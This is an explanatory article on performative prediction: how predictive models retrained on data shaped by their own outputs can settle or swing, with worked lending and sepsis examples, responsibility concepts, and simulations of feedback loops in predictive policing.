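# Responsibility for harm from AI systems that retrain on their own effects

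## What does it mean for a model to retrain on its own effects?

A predictive model is a computer program that uses recorded information about a case to estimate something unknown, such as whether a loan applicant will repay or whether a patient will return to the hospital within a month. Engineers build the model from training data, which consists of past cases with both their features (such as income, age or blood pressure) and a label, the outcome that followed. A fitting procedure adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until the estimates match the labels as closely as possible. Deployment means using the model on cases whose outcome nobody yet knows. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) separates the prediction from the decision rule that turns it into action. In the simplest rule, the institution sets a threshold and treats people whose predictions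 are above it differently from those below it.

Retraining means fitting a deployed model again, fully or in part, on data from the period since its release. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, researchers fitted a model to emergency triage records from 2016 and 2017, then simulated its use over the following six years. Its performance fell mainly between 2020 and 2022. Versions retrained every half-year did slightly better, averaging 0.893 against 0.875 for the original, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by their chance of admission. The model guided no real admissions, so its predictions could not have altered the later records. Once people act on a model's outputs, those outputs can alter the data used to retrain it.

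*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a warning system for septic shock. The system predicts a high probability that a patient's blood pressure will drop dangerously within six hours, so a doctor gives fluids and hydrocortisone at once, and the pressure holds. The hospital's database now contains a case with alarming features and a harmless outcome, and anyone who compares the prediction with the outcome will think the model overestimated the risk. When the model is next retrained, on this case and many like it, its estimate of the risk for such patients falls. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls this danger "updating away useful signals".

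Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 of every 100 such patients would suffer the drop without early treatment and 15 with it, and that the ward treats early whenever the estimated risk exceeds 30 percent. A model fitted to untreated patients puts the risk at 60 percent, so the ward treats early and 15 fall ill. A second model, fitted only to those newer records, puts the risk at 15 percent, so the ward stops treating early and 60 fall ill. A third model, fitted only to the records from that period, puts the risk at 60 percent again, and the cycle repeats. Every model matches its own training data, but every second one leads to 45 preventable cases per 100 patients. In a real hospital the swing would be milder, because new models would be fitted to a mix of old and new records and doctors would notice patients getting worse. Including the treatment as a feature would also help, if the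 records reliably show who received it and why.

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a model's outputs affect the data its next version trains on. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) gave the wider phenomenon its current name in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative when it influences the outcome it predicts, which can make the prediction less likely to come true or more likely. The sepsis alarm is self-negating, as is a traffic forecast that sends every driver down the same road. Hardt (2026) points out in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that online recommendations can be self-fulfilling, because users click on what the model ranks highly.

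### Three routes into the data

A model's outputs can determine which outcomes anyone observes. An employer who hires on a model's advice learns how well the successful candidates work but never learns how the rejected ones would have done. Statisticians call this problem selective labels. Outputs can also change the outcomes. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank charges an applicant a high interest rate because a model predicts a high risk of default, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Finally, outputs can change people. A news recommender, for example, can shift a reader's political opinions and so change what that reader clicks on next month.

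Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, divide feedback loops more finely, into five types. They model the path from person to decision as a chain of components and name each loop after the component that the decision feeds back into.

| Feedback loop | What the decision alters | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up to receive a decision at all | Which cases anyone observes |
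| ML model | Which cases enter the training or validation data | Which cases anyone observes |
| Outcome | What happens to the person afterwards | Outcomes |
| Individual | The person's actual traits or opinions | People |
| Feature | The measurements that stand in for those traits | People, or only their records |

The employer's loop is called an ML model loop. It exists only when the decision determines which candidates' outcomes enter the training data. If the employer learned how every candidate later performed, hired or not, the model could retrain indefinitely without this type of loop. A sampling loop starts earlier in the process. For example, speech assistants work worse for non-native speakers, so some of them stop using the product, and the next version trains on recordings with an even larger share of native-sounding speech. Engineers may have trouble noticing the problem because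 the people who would complain have stopped using the product.

The feature loop is an awkward fit for the three routes. When a borrower repays a loan and their credit score rises, the measurement has changed, but their underlying ability to repay may not have. Pagan and colleagues draw the same distinction within what they call adversarial loops, where people respond strategically to a decision rule. A student who studies harder to meet a college's published criteria really changes, while one who only drills for the entrance test just raises their score. They concede that much of the literature doesn't clearly separate these two kinds of change. Several loops can also run at once, and lending can involve all five.

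Pagan and colleagues then simulated each loop in a recommender system with 1,000 users. In the sampling version, users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to resemble those who had stayed. One group shrank from 504 members to 89 after 10,000 steps. The feature loop, however, reduced a bias. The simulation began with systematic underestimates of one group's interests, and these errors faded as clicks accumulated. Because the results follow from rules the researchers wrote into the simulation, they show that loops can have these effects but not how often real loops do. They also show that a feedback loop is not a harm in itself.

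### Drift from inside and outside

External drift is change in data for reasons unconnected with any model. In a recession, for example, borrowers lose their jobs and default more often, whether or not the bank uses a model. Self-induced drift is change in data, people or model behaviour caused by the system's own outputs. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) coined the term in its title for self-induced change in data. It contrasts this with the change a crash-prediction model trained only on summer data faces when it is first used on snowy roads. The paper also stresses that self-induced drift may be welcome. A collision alert that works well makes its own predictions wrong because drivers brake, but its purpose is to reduce collisions.

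In practice the two kinds of drift arrive together. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the data at time *t* as a mixture:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t

θ stands for the model's parameters, and the distribution map D(θ) gives the data that result from deploying a model with those parameters. P_t is the part of the data that the model does not affect, and α_t, a number between 0 and 1, is the size of that part. A bank in a recession observes only the left-hand side of the formula. It can see that defaults have risen, but not whether the rise comes from lost jobs, the interest rates that the model prompted, or both. The formula is also a simplification, because a mixture assigns each record to one source or the other, while a lost job and a high interest rate can together cause one borrower to default.

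The distinction may hardly matter to an engineer who wants better predictions next quarter, because retraining is the usual response either way, but it matters a good deal to a borrower who asks whether the bank's own system helped cause the default.

### Why a test before release can miss the harm

Before release, engineers usually test a model's predictions against historical data they have set aside. The outcomes in that data occurred before anyone acted on the model's outputs, so the test measures how well the model predicts outcomes that it hasn't influenced. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model with the lowest possible error on its initial data may have a much higher error on the data that results from its deployment.

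A larger test set would not cure this. Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, proves the point in a deliberately simple model of a market:

Y = μ(H) + βA + ε

The outcome Y depends on the history H, on the action A that someone takes because of the forecast, and on random noise ε. The coefficient β measures how strongly the action affects the outcome. In data from before deployment, nobody has acted on the forecast, so A is always zero and the term containing β vanishes. Every value of β therefore fits the data equally well. The model's error after deployment depends on β, but more pre-deployment data cannot help estimate β.

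Past data also can't reliably identify the better of two models. In Schmitt's worked example, the target is a signal plus noise. One forecaster predicts the full signal, and a cautious one predicts a quarter of it. Their mean squared errors on past data are 0.25 and 0.81, so any ordinary comparison favours the first. But if traders act on the forecasts and push the market against them, the errors become 2.07 for the full forecast and 0.42 for the cautious one, given Schmitt's feedback coefficient of 1.35 and an adoption intensity of 1. These errors are calculated from equations, and Schmitt presents the example as an illustration rather than a market model. Schmitt also proves that the gap stays small where actions barely move outcomes, and that randomising some of the actions makes it possible to estimate β. The usual test lacks evidence about how the world responds, and somebody has to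 intervene to get it.

Data recorded before a new version of a system is deployed may still reflect the influence of an earlier version. Scotland's health service uses a model called SPARRA to predict emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* raises this problem for SPARRA's fourth version, because general practitioners could already see the third version's scores and might intervene because of them.

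A model can also change the world without being retrained. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe hospital models that predict death. Doctors who read a high estimate may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that some models harm a group of patients when doctors use them for decisions, yet after deployment still separate high-risk from low-risk patients well, so monitoring accuracy would not reveal the harm. The same paper shows that if a model's predicted probabilities match observed frequencies both before and after deployment, then using it has not changed the data, and it was useless for decisions.

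A frozen model stays as it was when somebody approved it, but retraining carries the model's effects into its next set of parameters. In the mortality case, deaths that followed the withdrawal of treatment would enter the training data as further evidence that such patients die, and the next version could rate similar patients as even less likely to survive. The system's behaviour then changes after release without any engineer choosing the change. Meanwhile, records from before the first deployment, which are the natural comparison, grow older and less relevant. The same cycle arises outside medicine and banking, and Hardt extends the analysis to language models that train partly on text from earlier models.

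### Four senses of responsibility

Asking who is responsible for such a harm raises several questions, because "responsible" has several senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a sea captain, reprinted in the encyclopedia article *Responsibility*. As captain, he was responsible for the safety of his passengers. He drank every night and was responsible for the loss of his ship. He was rumoured to be insane, but the doctors thought him responsible for his actions. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's scheme to AI. It takes sanity for granted and uses four senses of responsibility.

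Causal responsibility means having been a cause of the harm, though not necessarily the only or main one. Under one suggested test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the result. In the invented sepsis ward, both the retraining schedule and the ward's policy of waiting for an alarm pass that test. Role responsibility is the duty that comes with a position, such as a duty to watch for harm and prevent it. Moral responsibility, in the sense that makes someone deserve blame, requires that the person helped to cause the harm, could have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a duty or an expected standard of care. Legal liability is exposure to legal sanction, which may be punishment but in most disputes over drift will mean owing compensation.

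Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary but not sufficient for blame and liability. For liability, that is slightly too strict. *What's my role?* (2024) points out that the law can hold someone vicariously responsible for harm they did not help cause, as when an employer pays for an employee's negligence. Causation, duty, blame and liability therefore need not fall on the same party. On the sepsis ward, the supplier that set the retraining schedule helped cause the missed alarms, while the hospital may have had the duty to notice them. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the swing, perhaps nobody deserves blame (philosophers call this alleged result a responsibility gap), but a court might still order someone to pay. The model itself can be a cause, but on Porter and colleagues' account it can neither deserve blame nor owe anyone money.

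## Does repeated retraining settle, and is the result correct?

In the invented sepsis ward, retraining never settled, and the estimated risk kept swinging between 60 and 15 percent. Other feedback loops do settle, and much of the theory of performative prediction is about when this happens.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern raised a version of this question when he argued that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) retells the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in the 1950s. Their reply can be pictured as a graph with the published prediction on the horizontal axis and the outcome it causes on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. A prediction comes true wherever the curve meets the diagonal, where the two are equal. An unbroken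 curve from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal somewhere, so at least one prediction will still be true after publication. The sepsis ward's curve breaks at the treatment threshold of 30 percent, where it drops from 60 percent to 15 and so passes from above the diagonal to below it without meeting it.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues carried the question over to models with many parameters, which make a separate prediction for each person. They combine the distribution map D(θ), the data that follow from deploying model θ, with a loss function ℓ(z; θ), which gives the penalty for the model's error on a single record z. The performative risk is the average penalty (E stands for an average) on the data that the model itself produces:

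PR(θ) = E ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

θ appears twice because the model both makes the predictions and shapes the records that test them. Retraining ignores the second role. It takes the data produced by the current model θ_t as given and looks for the model that fits them best:

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises E ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ_t)

A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk, where each candidate is judged on the data it would itself produce. An institution can test for a stable point by retraining its model and checking whether it changes. It has no such test for the performative optimum, because its records don't show how people would respond to models it has never deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, because the model looks optimal on the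 data it produces even if a better one exists.

The main theorem gives a condition under which retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model:

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε measures how strongly the model affects the data. The distance between the data distributions that two models produce is at most ε times the distance between the models' parameters. The distance between two distributions is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, as if they were piles of earth. The strong convexity γ measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of its lowest point, and when γ is high, the best-fitting model shifts less as the data change. The smoothness constant β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. When β is high, a small change in the data can shift the best-fitting model a lot.

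The proof compares two models that are one unit apart. Their data differ by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Because the loss has curvature γ, this moves the best-fitting model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining brings the two models closer together, and further rounds shrink the gap towards zero.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to settle if any one of the conditions is dropped. If the outcome equals 1 + εθ and the loss is squared error, there is no stable point at ε = 1, and above 1 the predictions diverge. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, retraining can alternate between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. If the outcome jumps, no finite ε describes it. In their example, which has the same structure as the sepsis ward, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so the retrained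 predictions alternate between 1 and 0.

Despite these counterexamples, retraining can settle in systems that don't meet the condition. The same researchers simulated a lender using 18,357 real credit records and an invented rule by which applicants adjust three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer. One version of retraining, which takes only a small step towards the best fit each time, settled when applicants responded weakly but not when they responded strongly. None of the settings met the theoretical condition for that version, including those where it settled.

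Later work has widened the range of methods known to settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online algorithm, which updates a model as data arrive, converges to stability if it has sublinear regret. Sublinear regret means that, in the long run, the algorithm's average loss is no higher than that of the best single model in hindsight. Convergence may therefore be fairly common, but whether it is desirable depends on the model it produces.

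### A lender whose forecasts come true

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bank lends to a large group of similar applicants. It summarises them in one number θ, their predicted probability of default, and charges a higher interest rate when θ is higher. The higher rate makes repayment harder, so the true default rate is

p(θ) = 0.2 + 0.5θ

A fifth of the borrowers would default even at the lowest interest rate. The bank fits its first model to loans made at that rate, so the model predicts a default probability of 0.2. The bank then retrains the model after each round of lending, using only the latest loans.

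| Predicted risk θ | Default rate that follows | Underestimate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30% | 10 points | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 35% | 5 points | 0.23 |
| 0.35 | 37.5% | 2.5 points | 0.235 |
| 0.375 | 38.75% | 1.25 points | 0.2375 |
| 0.4 (limit) | 40% | none | 0.24 |

For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the limit on ε is 1. Here ε is the slope of the line, 0.5, so the theorem applies. The distance to the stable point halves with every retraining, as the proof implies. At the stable point the model is perfectly calibrated, since it predicts that 40 percent will default and 40 percent do. Anyone monitoring its accuracy would find nothing to correct. But the default rate has doubled, and the bank's interest rates caused the entire increase.

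The last column of the table goes the wrong way for the bank as well. Each retraining removes half of the underestimate, yet the squared error after deployment rises. Because every borrower either defaults (1) or repays (0), the average squared error is p − 2pθ + θ². Putting in the formula for p gives

PR(θ) = 0.2 + 0.1θ

As the default rate approaches 50 percent, individual outcomes get harder to predict, and this increases the loss by more than better calibration reduces it. The performative risk is therefore lowest at θ = 0. That model is wrong, since it predicts that nobody will default and 20 percent do, but no other model leads to fewer defaults. Retraining will never lead to this model. Even a bank that started at θ = 0 would see a default rate of 20 percent, raise its prediction to 0.2, and then keep raising it with each retraining, as in the table.

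Perdomo and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between stable points and performative optima when the loss is strongly convex and not too responsive to changes in the data. The bound is 2L_zε/γ, where L_z is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. In the lending example the bound is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4, both large on a scale from 0 to 1. With other losses there may be no bound. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example with squared error in which the model affects how widely the outcomes spread. The stable point stays the same however strong this effect is, and its performative risk can exceed the lowest possible by any amount.

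If borrowers are more sensitive to the interest rate, so that the default rate is 0.2 + 0.9θ, capped at 1, retraining from 0.2 gives 0.38, 0.54, 0.69, 0.82, 0.94 and then 1. By the sixth retraining, the bank predicts that everyone will default and charges accordingly. Everyone then defaults, so the prediction error is zero. The theorem's condition still holds because 0.9 is less than 1, so retraining converges to a unique stable point.

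With the steeper slope, the performative optimum is the same model that retraining settles on. Its error is zero, which is the lowest possible, so a bank that minimised performative risk directly would go straight to universal default. Minimising performative risk spared the borrowers when the slope was gentler, but here it ruins them. Squared error doesn't account for their welfare. Minimising it favours outcomes that are easy to predict, and a group in which everybody defaults is as easy to predict as one in which nobody does.

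Neither convergence nor accuracy, then, is evidence that a model is harmless. Fybish and Susnjak similarly conclude from their literature review that retraining a model until it stops changing may defeat the purpose of deploying it. They advise redesigning the model, rather than "black-box" retraining, where errors are too serious to leave decisions to algorithms alone.

### Learning and steering

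An institution can lower its performative risk in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate by adding and subtracting the same quantity. Let φ be the model now in use, θ a possible replacement, and Risk(θ, D) the average loss of θ on data D. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Learning lowers the term before the plus sign by fitting the new model to the world as it is under the current model, while steering lowers the term in brackets by moving the world to where the new model has less error.

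In the gentler lending example, the bank is at its stable point of 0.4 and has an error of 0.24. The model θ = 0 has an error of 0.40 on current data, but deploying it would reduce defaults. The term in brackets is −0.20, which brings the total to 0.20. Retraining uses only current data, so it would not lead the bank to this model. In the harsher example, a bank that now predicts 0.2 has an error of 0.27. The model θ = 1 would have an error of 0.62 on current data, and a steering term of −0.62 would cancel all of it. Steering lowers the error in both examples, but in the first it does so by no longer harming people, and in the second by harming them until they become predictable.

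Steering can also work through exaggerated predictions. Perdomo and colleagues describe two groups whose chances of an outcome are equally far above and below 50 percent, and whose outcomes move towards the predictions made about them. Suppose the chances are 70 and 30 percent without any influence, and a prediction moves each group's chance further from 50 percent by a fifth of the distance between the prediction and 50 percent. The stable point predicts 75 and 25 percent, and the true rates match. The performative optimum predicts 83 and 17 percent, while the true rates become 77 and 23 percent. It overstates the difference between the groups because doing so widens the actual difference, and people with more extreme chances are easier to predict.

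Multicalibration is a stricter standard of accuracy that requires predictions to match outcomes on average within many subgroups and at every level of predicted risk. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that an institution can efficiently find such predictions however outcomes respond to them, even with sudden jumps, as long as the outcomes stay within a known range, the features don't respond, and the predictions may include some randomness. This result is much more general than what economists established in the 1950s. But Perdomo also proves that, because multicalibration only requires predictions to match the outcomes that follow them, a predictor can meet the standard and still explain none of the variation in outcomes, with the highest performative risk of any model under comparison.

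Perdomo notes that the loss function can express which outcome the institution wants instead of measuring error. If the bank minimised defaults, θ = 0 would be best with either slope. The bank would then no longer be forecasting, and it would have to lend to everyone as if the loans were safe, which a commercial bank may not be willing to do. Its ability to steer outcomes also depends on whether borrowers can go elsewhere, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss under the name "performative power".

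### Strong influence and slow responses

The lending formula belongs to a family that Hardt analyses in general, in which the expected outcome is a part that the model does not affect plus a multiple of the prediction. Hardt calls the unaffected part the stable signal (0.2 in the example) and proves that retraining can converge however strong the positive feedback is, provided that engineers add a large enough penalty on big predictions. Such penalties are a standard device called regularisation, which normally stops a model from fitting noise. In the harsher example, a penalty equal in weight to the squared error turns the update into

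θ_{t+1} = (0.2 + 0.9θ_t) / 2

With the penalty, retraining settles at a predicted default rate of about 0.18, and 36 percent of borrowers default instead of all of them. The penalty prevents the collapse by making the model predict half the true rate. This is useful for keeping a loop under control, but it also shows that a model can produce better outcomes by being inaccurate.

Hardt also lets the strength of the influence differ from case to case, which has a troubling consequence for lending. Without a penalty, the stable point for each borrower is the stable signal divided by one minus the slope. Suppose two borrowers would each have a 20 percent chance of default at the lowest interest rate. The first has savings and a slope of 0.2, while the second has no savings and a slope of 0.5. Retraining settles on a risk of 25 percent for the first and 40 percent for the second, and repayment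 records will match both figures. The difference comes entirely from how much a higher interest rate raises each borrower's risk of default.

In this family, three successive models are enough to calculate the slope. The bank's predictions rose by 0.10 and then by 0.05, which gives a slope of 0.5, so the bank could have calculated the stable point of 0.4 after two retrainings. The method fails when the environment also drifts. If a recession added three percentage points to the default rate before the second retraining, the steps would be 0.10 and 0.08, and the bank would wrongly infer a slope of 0.8 and a stable point of 0.7.

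The examples so far assume that everyone responds to a new model immediately. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) replaces the distribution map with a transition map, so the next data depend on both the deployed model and the current data. In the gentler lending example, suppose that only a fifth of the loans move to the new interest rate each quarter and the bank retrains quarterly. Defaults then rise from 20 percent to 22, 23.8 and 25.4 percent over the first three quarters, reach 33 percent after ten, and eventually settle at the same 40 percent as before. The forecast is never wrong by more than two points in any quarter. A review that compared each model only with its predecessor could easily attribute the change to ordinary drift.

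In their survey, Kehrenberg and colleagues contrast drivers, who adapt to a navigation system within hours, with loan applicants, who may need years to work out how a lender's model treats them. If an institution can learn how people respond only by deploying models and waiting, finding a good model may take impractically long, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution. Even a model that would be best once everyone has adapted can perform badly until then.

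### Learning from a sample that has already reacted

The theorem above concerns whole populations, but institutions learn from samples. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well a model will do on a population if its predictions have already changed the sample it trained on. Their example is an employment service that tries out a model in Bavaria before using it throughout Germany. The model predicts who will stay unemployed for long, job centres offer those people training, and the training helps them find work.

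They prove upper limits on how far such a model's error can exceed its training error. The limits grow with the share of people in the sample whose data changed after the predictions, so the more an institution's use of a model changes the people in its sample, the less its data can guarantee about the model's accuracy for anyone else. In the worst case, the predictions come true in the sample but turn out wrong in the wider population, and a successful trial would then be misleading about how well the model works outside the sample.

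Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the limits with German labour-market records. In a cohort of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one changed feature after 14 days. A model refitted to the changed data is guaranteed, with 95 percent confidence, to have an error on the population no more than 0.3 above its training error. A model that gave everyone a 50 percent chance would have an average error of 0.69 on the same measure. Nearly all of the 0.3 comes from the 3 percent of people whose data changed, and only 0.01 from the limited size of the sample. A second exercise simulated job training for between 1 and 50 percent of a cohort and assumed that it always led to a job. The guarantee weakened as more people received the training. Neither exercise measures a model's real effect, because that would require past predictions, which archives seldom contain.

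The paper's practical advice goes against the usual practice of retraining. The initial model has the tightest guarantee of any in the sequence, and the later samples are most useful for estimating how many people will react when the service goes nationwide. The researchers also describe the retrained models as generalising worse, but they do not prove this. A weaker guarantee on a model's error allows a larger error but does not show that one occurs.

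### Assumptions that real systems break

Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a distribution map by deploying one model after another and observing the response to each. Doing so could be very expensive or even unethical, and the map would cover only the models that were tried. Most experiments in the field instead combine a real dataset with an invented rule for how people react. So although a bank can define the theorem's ε, it will rarely know its value.

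Engineers can check for strong convexity because it is a property of the loss and the model, but ordinary neural networks lack it. For these networks, the survey reports weaker results, in which retraining reaches models that small adjustments would barely improve. Other work assumes that people respond to a model's outputs and not to its parameters, which they seldom know. This assumption makes the convexity requirement much easier to meet. Sample size is also an obstacle, because in the guarantee that Perdomo and colleagues give for finite data, the number of records needed at each retraining grows exponentially with the number of features.

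The basic theory also assumes that a single institution acts on a world that doesn't otherwise change. Real borrowers deal with several lenders, each of which retrains on behaviour that the others have influenced. Some models of this situation settle, but the survey cites work in which others become chaotic. Recessions and changes in the law also shift the data, so there may be no fixed point to reach.

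Finally, the theory assumes that the institution sees the outcomes its model leads to. The bank in the worked example lends to everyone, but a real bank sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it approves. This is the problem of selective labels, named in the title of *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026). A model can then appear to have settled because the data exclude rejected applicants whose outcomes might have shown its predictions were wrong.

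## Do police forecasts produce the crime data they learn from?

Police data also suffer from selective labels, because officers on patrol can only notice offences where they patrol. If a program chooses those places and then learns from what the officers record there, its forecasts may look right only because the officers followed them. Critics of predictive policing often warn of this feedback loop, and most of the evidence for it comes from mathematics and simulation.

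### What PredPol learned from

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes reported incidents, which residents bring to the police, for example by calling 911, from discovered incidents, which officers observe themselves where the forecast has sent them. Police usually record a burglary because the victim calls. Drug possession rarely has a victim who would call, so police tend to record it because an officer was nearby and looked. More patrols therefore lead to more discovered incidents, but not necessarily more reported ones.

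PredPol, renamed Geolitica in 2021, was one of the largest American vendors of crime forecasts. Its software adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks, on the theory that a burglary makes another one nearby more likely for a while. The expected rate of incidents in area *r* at time *t* is

λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

Each area has its own background rate, μ_r. The sum covers the area's earlier incidents, at times t_i. Each incident initially raises the expected rate by θω, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω. The software refitted the model as new records came in and gave officers a list of boxes, about 500 feet on each side, where it predicted the most crime. It used only the type, place and time of past crimes. The formula has no term for the number of officers present, so it can't distinguish an area with more crime from an area with more police.

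### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. To find out what the records missed, they estimated drug use by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were poor and non-white, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas elsewhere.

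The algorithm's forecasts for each day of 2011 mostly picked places that were already over-represented in the records. If the police had followed the forecasts, they would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

This first result involves no feedback loop, because the algorithm only reproduced a bias that officers had created without it. To model a loop, Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation in which, each time the algorithm selected an area, they raised the number of crimes observed there by 20 percent and added the extra crimes to the data for later forecasts. The gap between the higher predicted rates in targeted areas and those elsewhere then kept growing. The 20 percent was an assumption about how much more crime officers would find, and nobody had measured it in Oakland. The study also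 didn't use any actual PredPol predictions, as the American news organisation The Markup (2021) later pointed out.

The company said that it used neither arrests nor drug offences. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (Human Rights Data Analysis Group, 2016), Lum replied that the Oakland data also included incidents without an arrest, and that she and Isaac had chosen drug crime because a survey offered an independent comparison. She added that any police dataset would reflect uneven police attention or uneven reporting by residents. Her reply is a good answer about bias in the starting data, but it gives weaker support to the claim of a feedback loop, since a burglary victim's decision to call the police doesn't obviously depend on where a forecast sent the patrol car.

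### An urn with two colours

Ensign and colleagues reduce the problem to one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds red balls for incidents recorded in A and black balls for those recorded in B. Every day someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour goes in. The balls therefore serve as the crime statistics and also determine each area's chance of being patrolled.

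Suppose first that the officer is equally likely to find a crime in either area. If 70 percent of the balls are red, 70 percent of patrols go to A, and on average 70 percent of new incidents come from A, so the new records appear to confirm the old ones. The same is true of any other split, so every split is a stable point in the sense of the previous section. The final split depends on the starting counts and on luck. The final share of red balls follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. If it starts with 609 red and 379 black balls, it will almost certainly end within five points of 62 percent red, even though the two areas are identical.

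Now let the officer find a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B. With n_A and n_B balls in the urn and discovery rates λ_A and λ_B, the chance that the next new ball belongs to B is

n_B λ_B / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

When the balls are split evenly, B receives 52.4 percent of new ones, which is its correct share of patrols. But once B has 52.4 percent of the balls, it gets more of the visits, and its share of new balls rises to 54.8 percent. B's share of new balls is always larger than its share of existing ones, except when it has none of the balls or all of them. Ensign and colleagues prove that every patrol eventually goes to B, although B has only a tenth more crime.

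The proof describes the limit, which can take a very long time to approach. With rates this close, A's count grows roughly as the 10/11 power of B's. For B to go from half of the patrols to nine tenths, its count would have to grow about 31 billion-fold, which no police force would ever see. The drift is much faster when the rates differ more. It is also much faster when the system discounts or drops old incidents, because each new incident then has more influence on the next forecast. PredPol did both, since the effect of an incident faded over time and the software trained only on a limited period.

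In their own Oakland simulation, Ensign and colleagues added forgetting by giving each ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing every day. They simulated the two areas with the most recorded incidents and used those totals, 609 and 379, as the starting counts. Survey-based estimates of drug use set the rates of new discoveries at 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. The correct patrol share for the first area was therefore 3.69 / (3.69 + 2.82), or 56.7 percent. Over 1,000 runs of 1,000 simulated days each, the first area's share converged to 100 percent.

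The researchers found complete concentration on one area only in the urn model. When they retrained PredPol's algorithm daily on the previous 180 days of simulated incidents, the patrol shares fluctuated widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct figure.

### What calls from residents change

Residents can report crimes in both areas, wherever the officer happens to be. Let *w* be the weight that the system gives to discovered incidents and 1 − *w* the weight it gives to reports, and assume that both reflect the true crime rates. The share of patrols in A, written *x*, settles where new incidents arrive in the same proportion as the old ones:

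x = λ_A(wx + 1 − w) / [λ_A(wx + 1 − w) + λ_B(w(1 − x) + 1 − w)]

In each bracket, the term with *x* comes from the officer's visits and 1 − *w* comes from the residents, whose reports don't depend on *x*. For the two Oakland areas, the equation gives these shares:

| Weight on residents' reports | Long-run share of patrols in the first area |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 25% | 66% |
| 50% | 60% |
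| 100% | 56.7% (correct) |

Even a small weight on reports prevents the complete runaway, because the second area always has some recorded incidents. The error disappears only when the system ignores discovered incidents. With equal weights, the error is about three percentage points, which might matter little next to the other errors in a crime forecast. PredPol's choice of data is central to the dispute because a system that learns only from victims' calls avoids the urn's feedback loop, provided patrols don't affect who calls.

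### A repair and its assumptions

Ensign and colleagues propose filtering the data that go into the forecasting software, without changing the software itself. The force discards each discovered incident with a probability equal to the share of patrols sent to the area where it was found. Suppose two areas have the same amount of crime, but A gets 90 percent of the patrols and B gets 10 percent. Of every 100 discovered incidents, 90 come from A and 10 from B. The force discards 90 percent of those from A and 10 percent of those from B, which leaves nine from each. The same arithmetic works when crime rates differ, and with this filter the urn model settles at the correct split.

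In this example, the filter discards 82 of 100 records. A police force could instead keep them all and give less weight to incidents from heavily patrolled areas, just as survey statisticians give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled. When Ensign and colleagues applied their filter to PredPol's inputs, its forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct ratio.

The repair corrects for how often officers visit an area, but not for how hard they look once there. If officers search more people per visit in A, A will still appear to have more crime. The repair also leaves residents' reports uncorrected, on the assumption that they track true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence against this assumption, and say their solutions might stop working without it.

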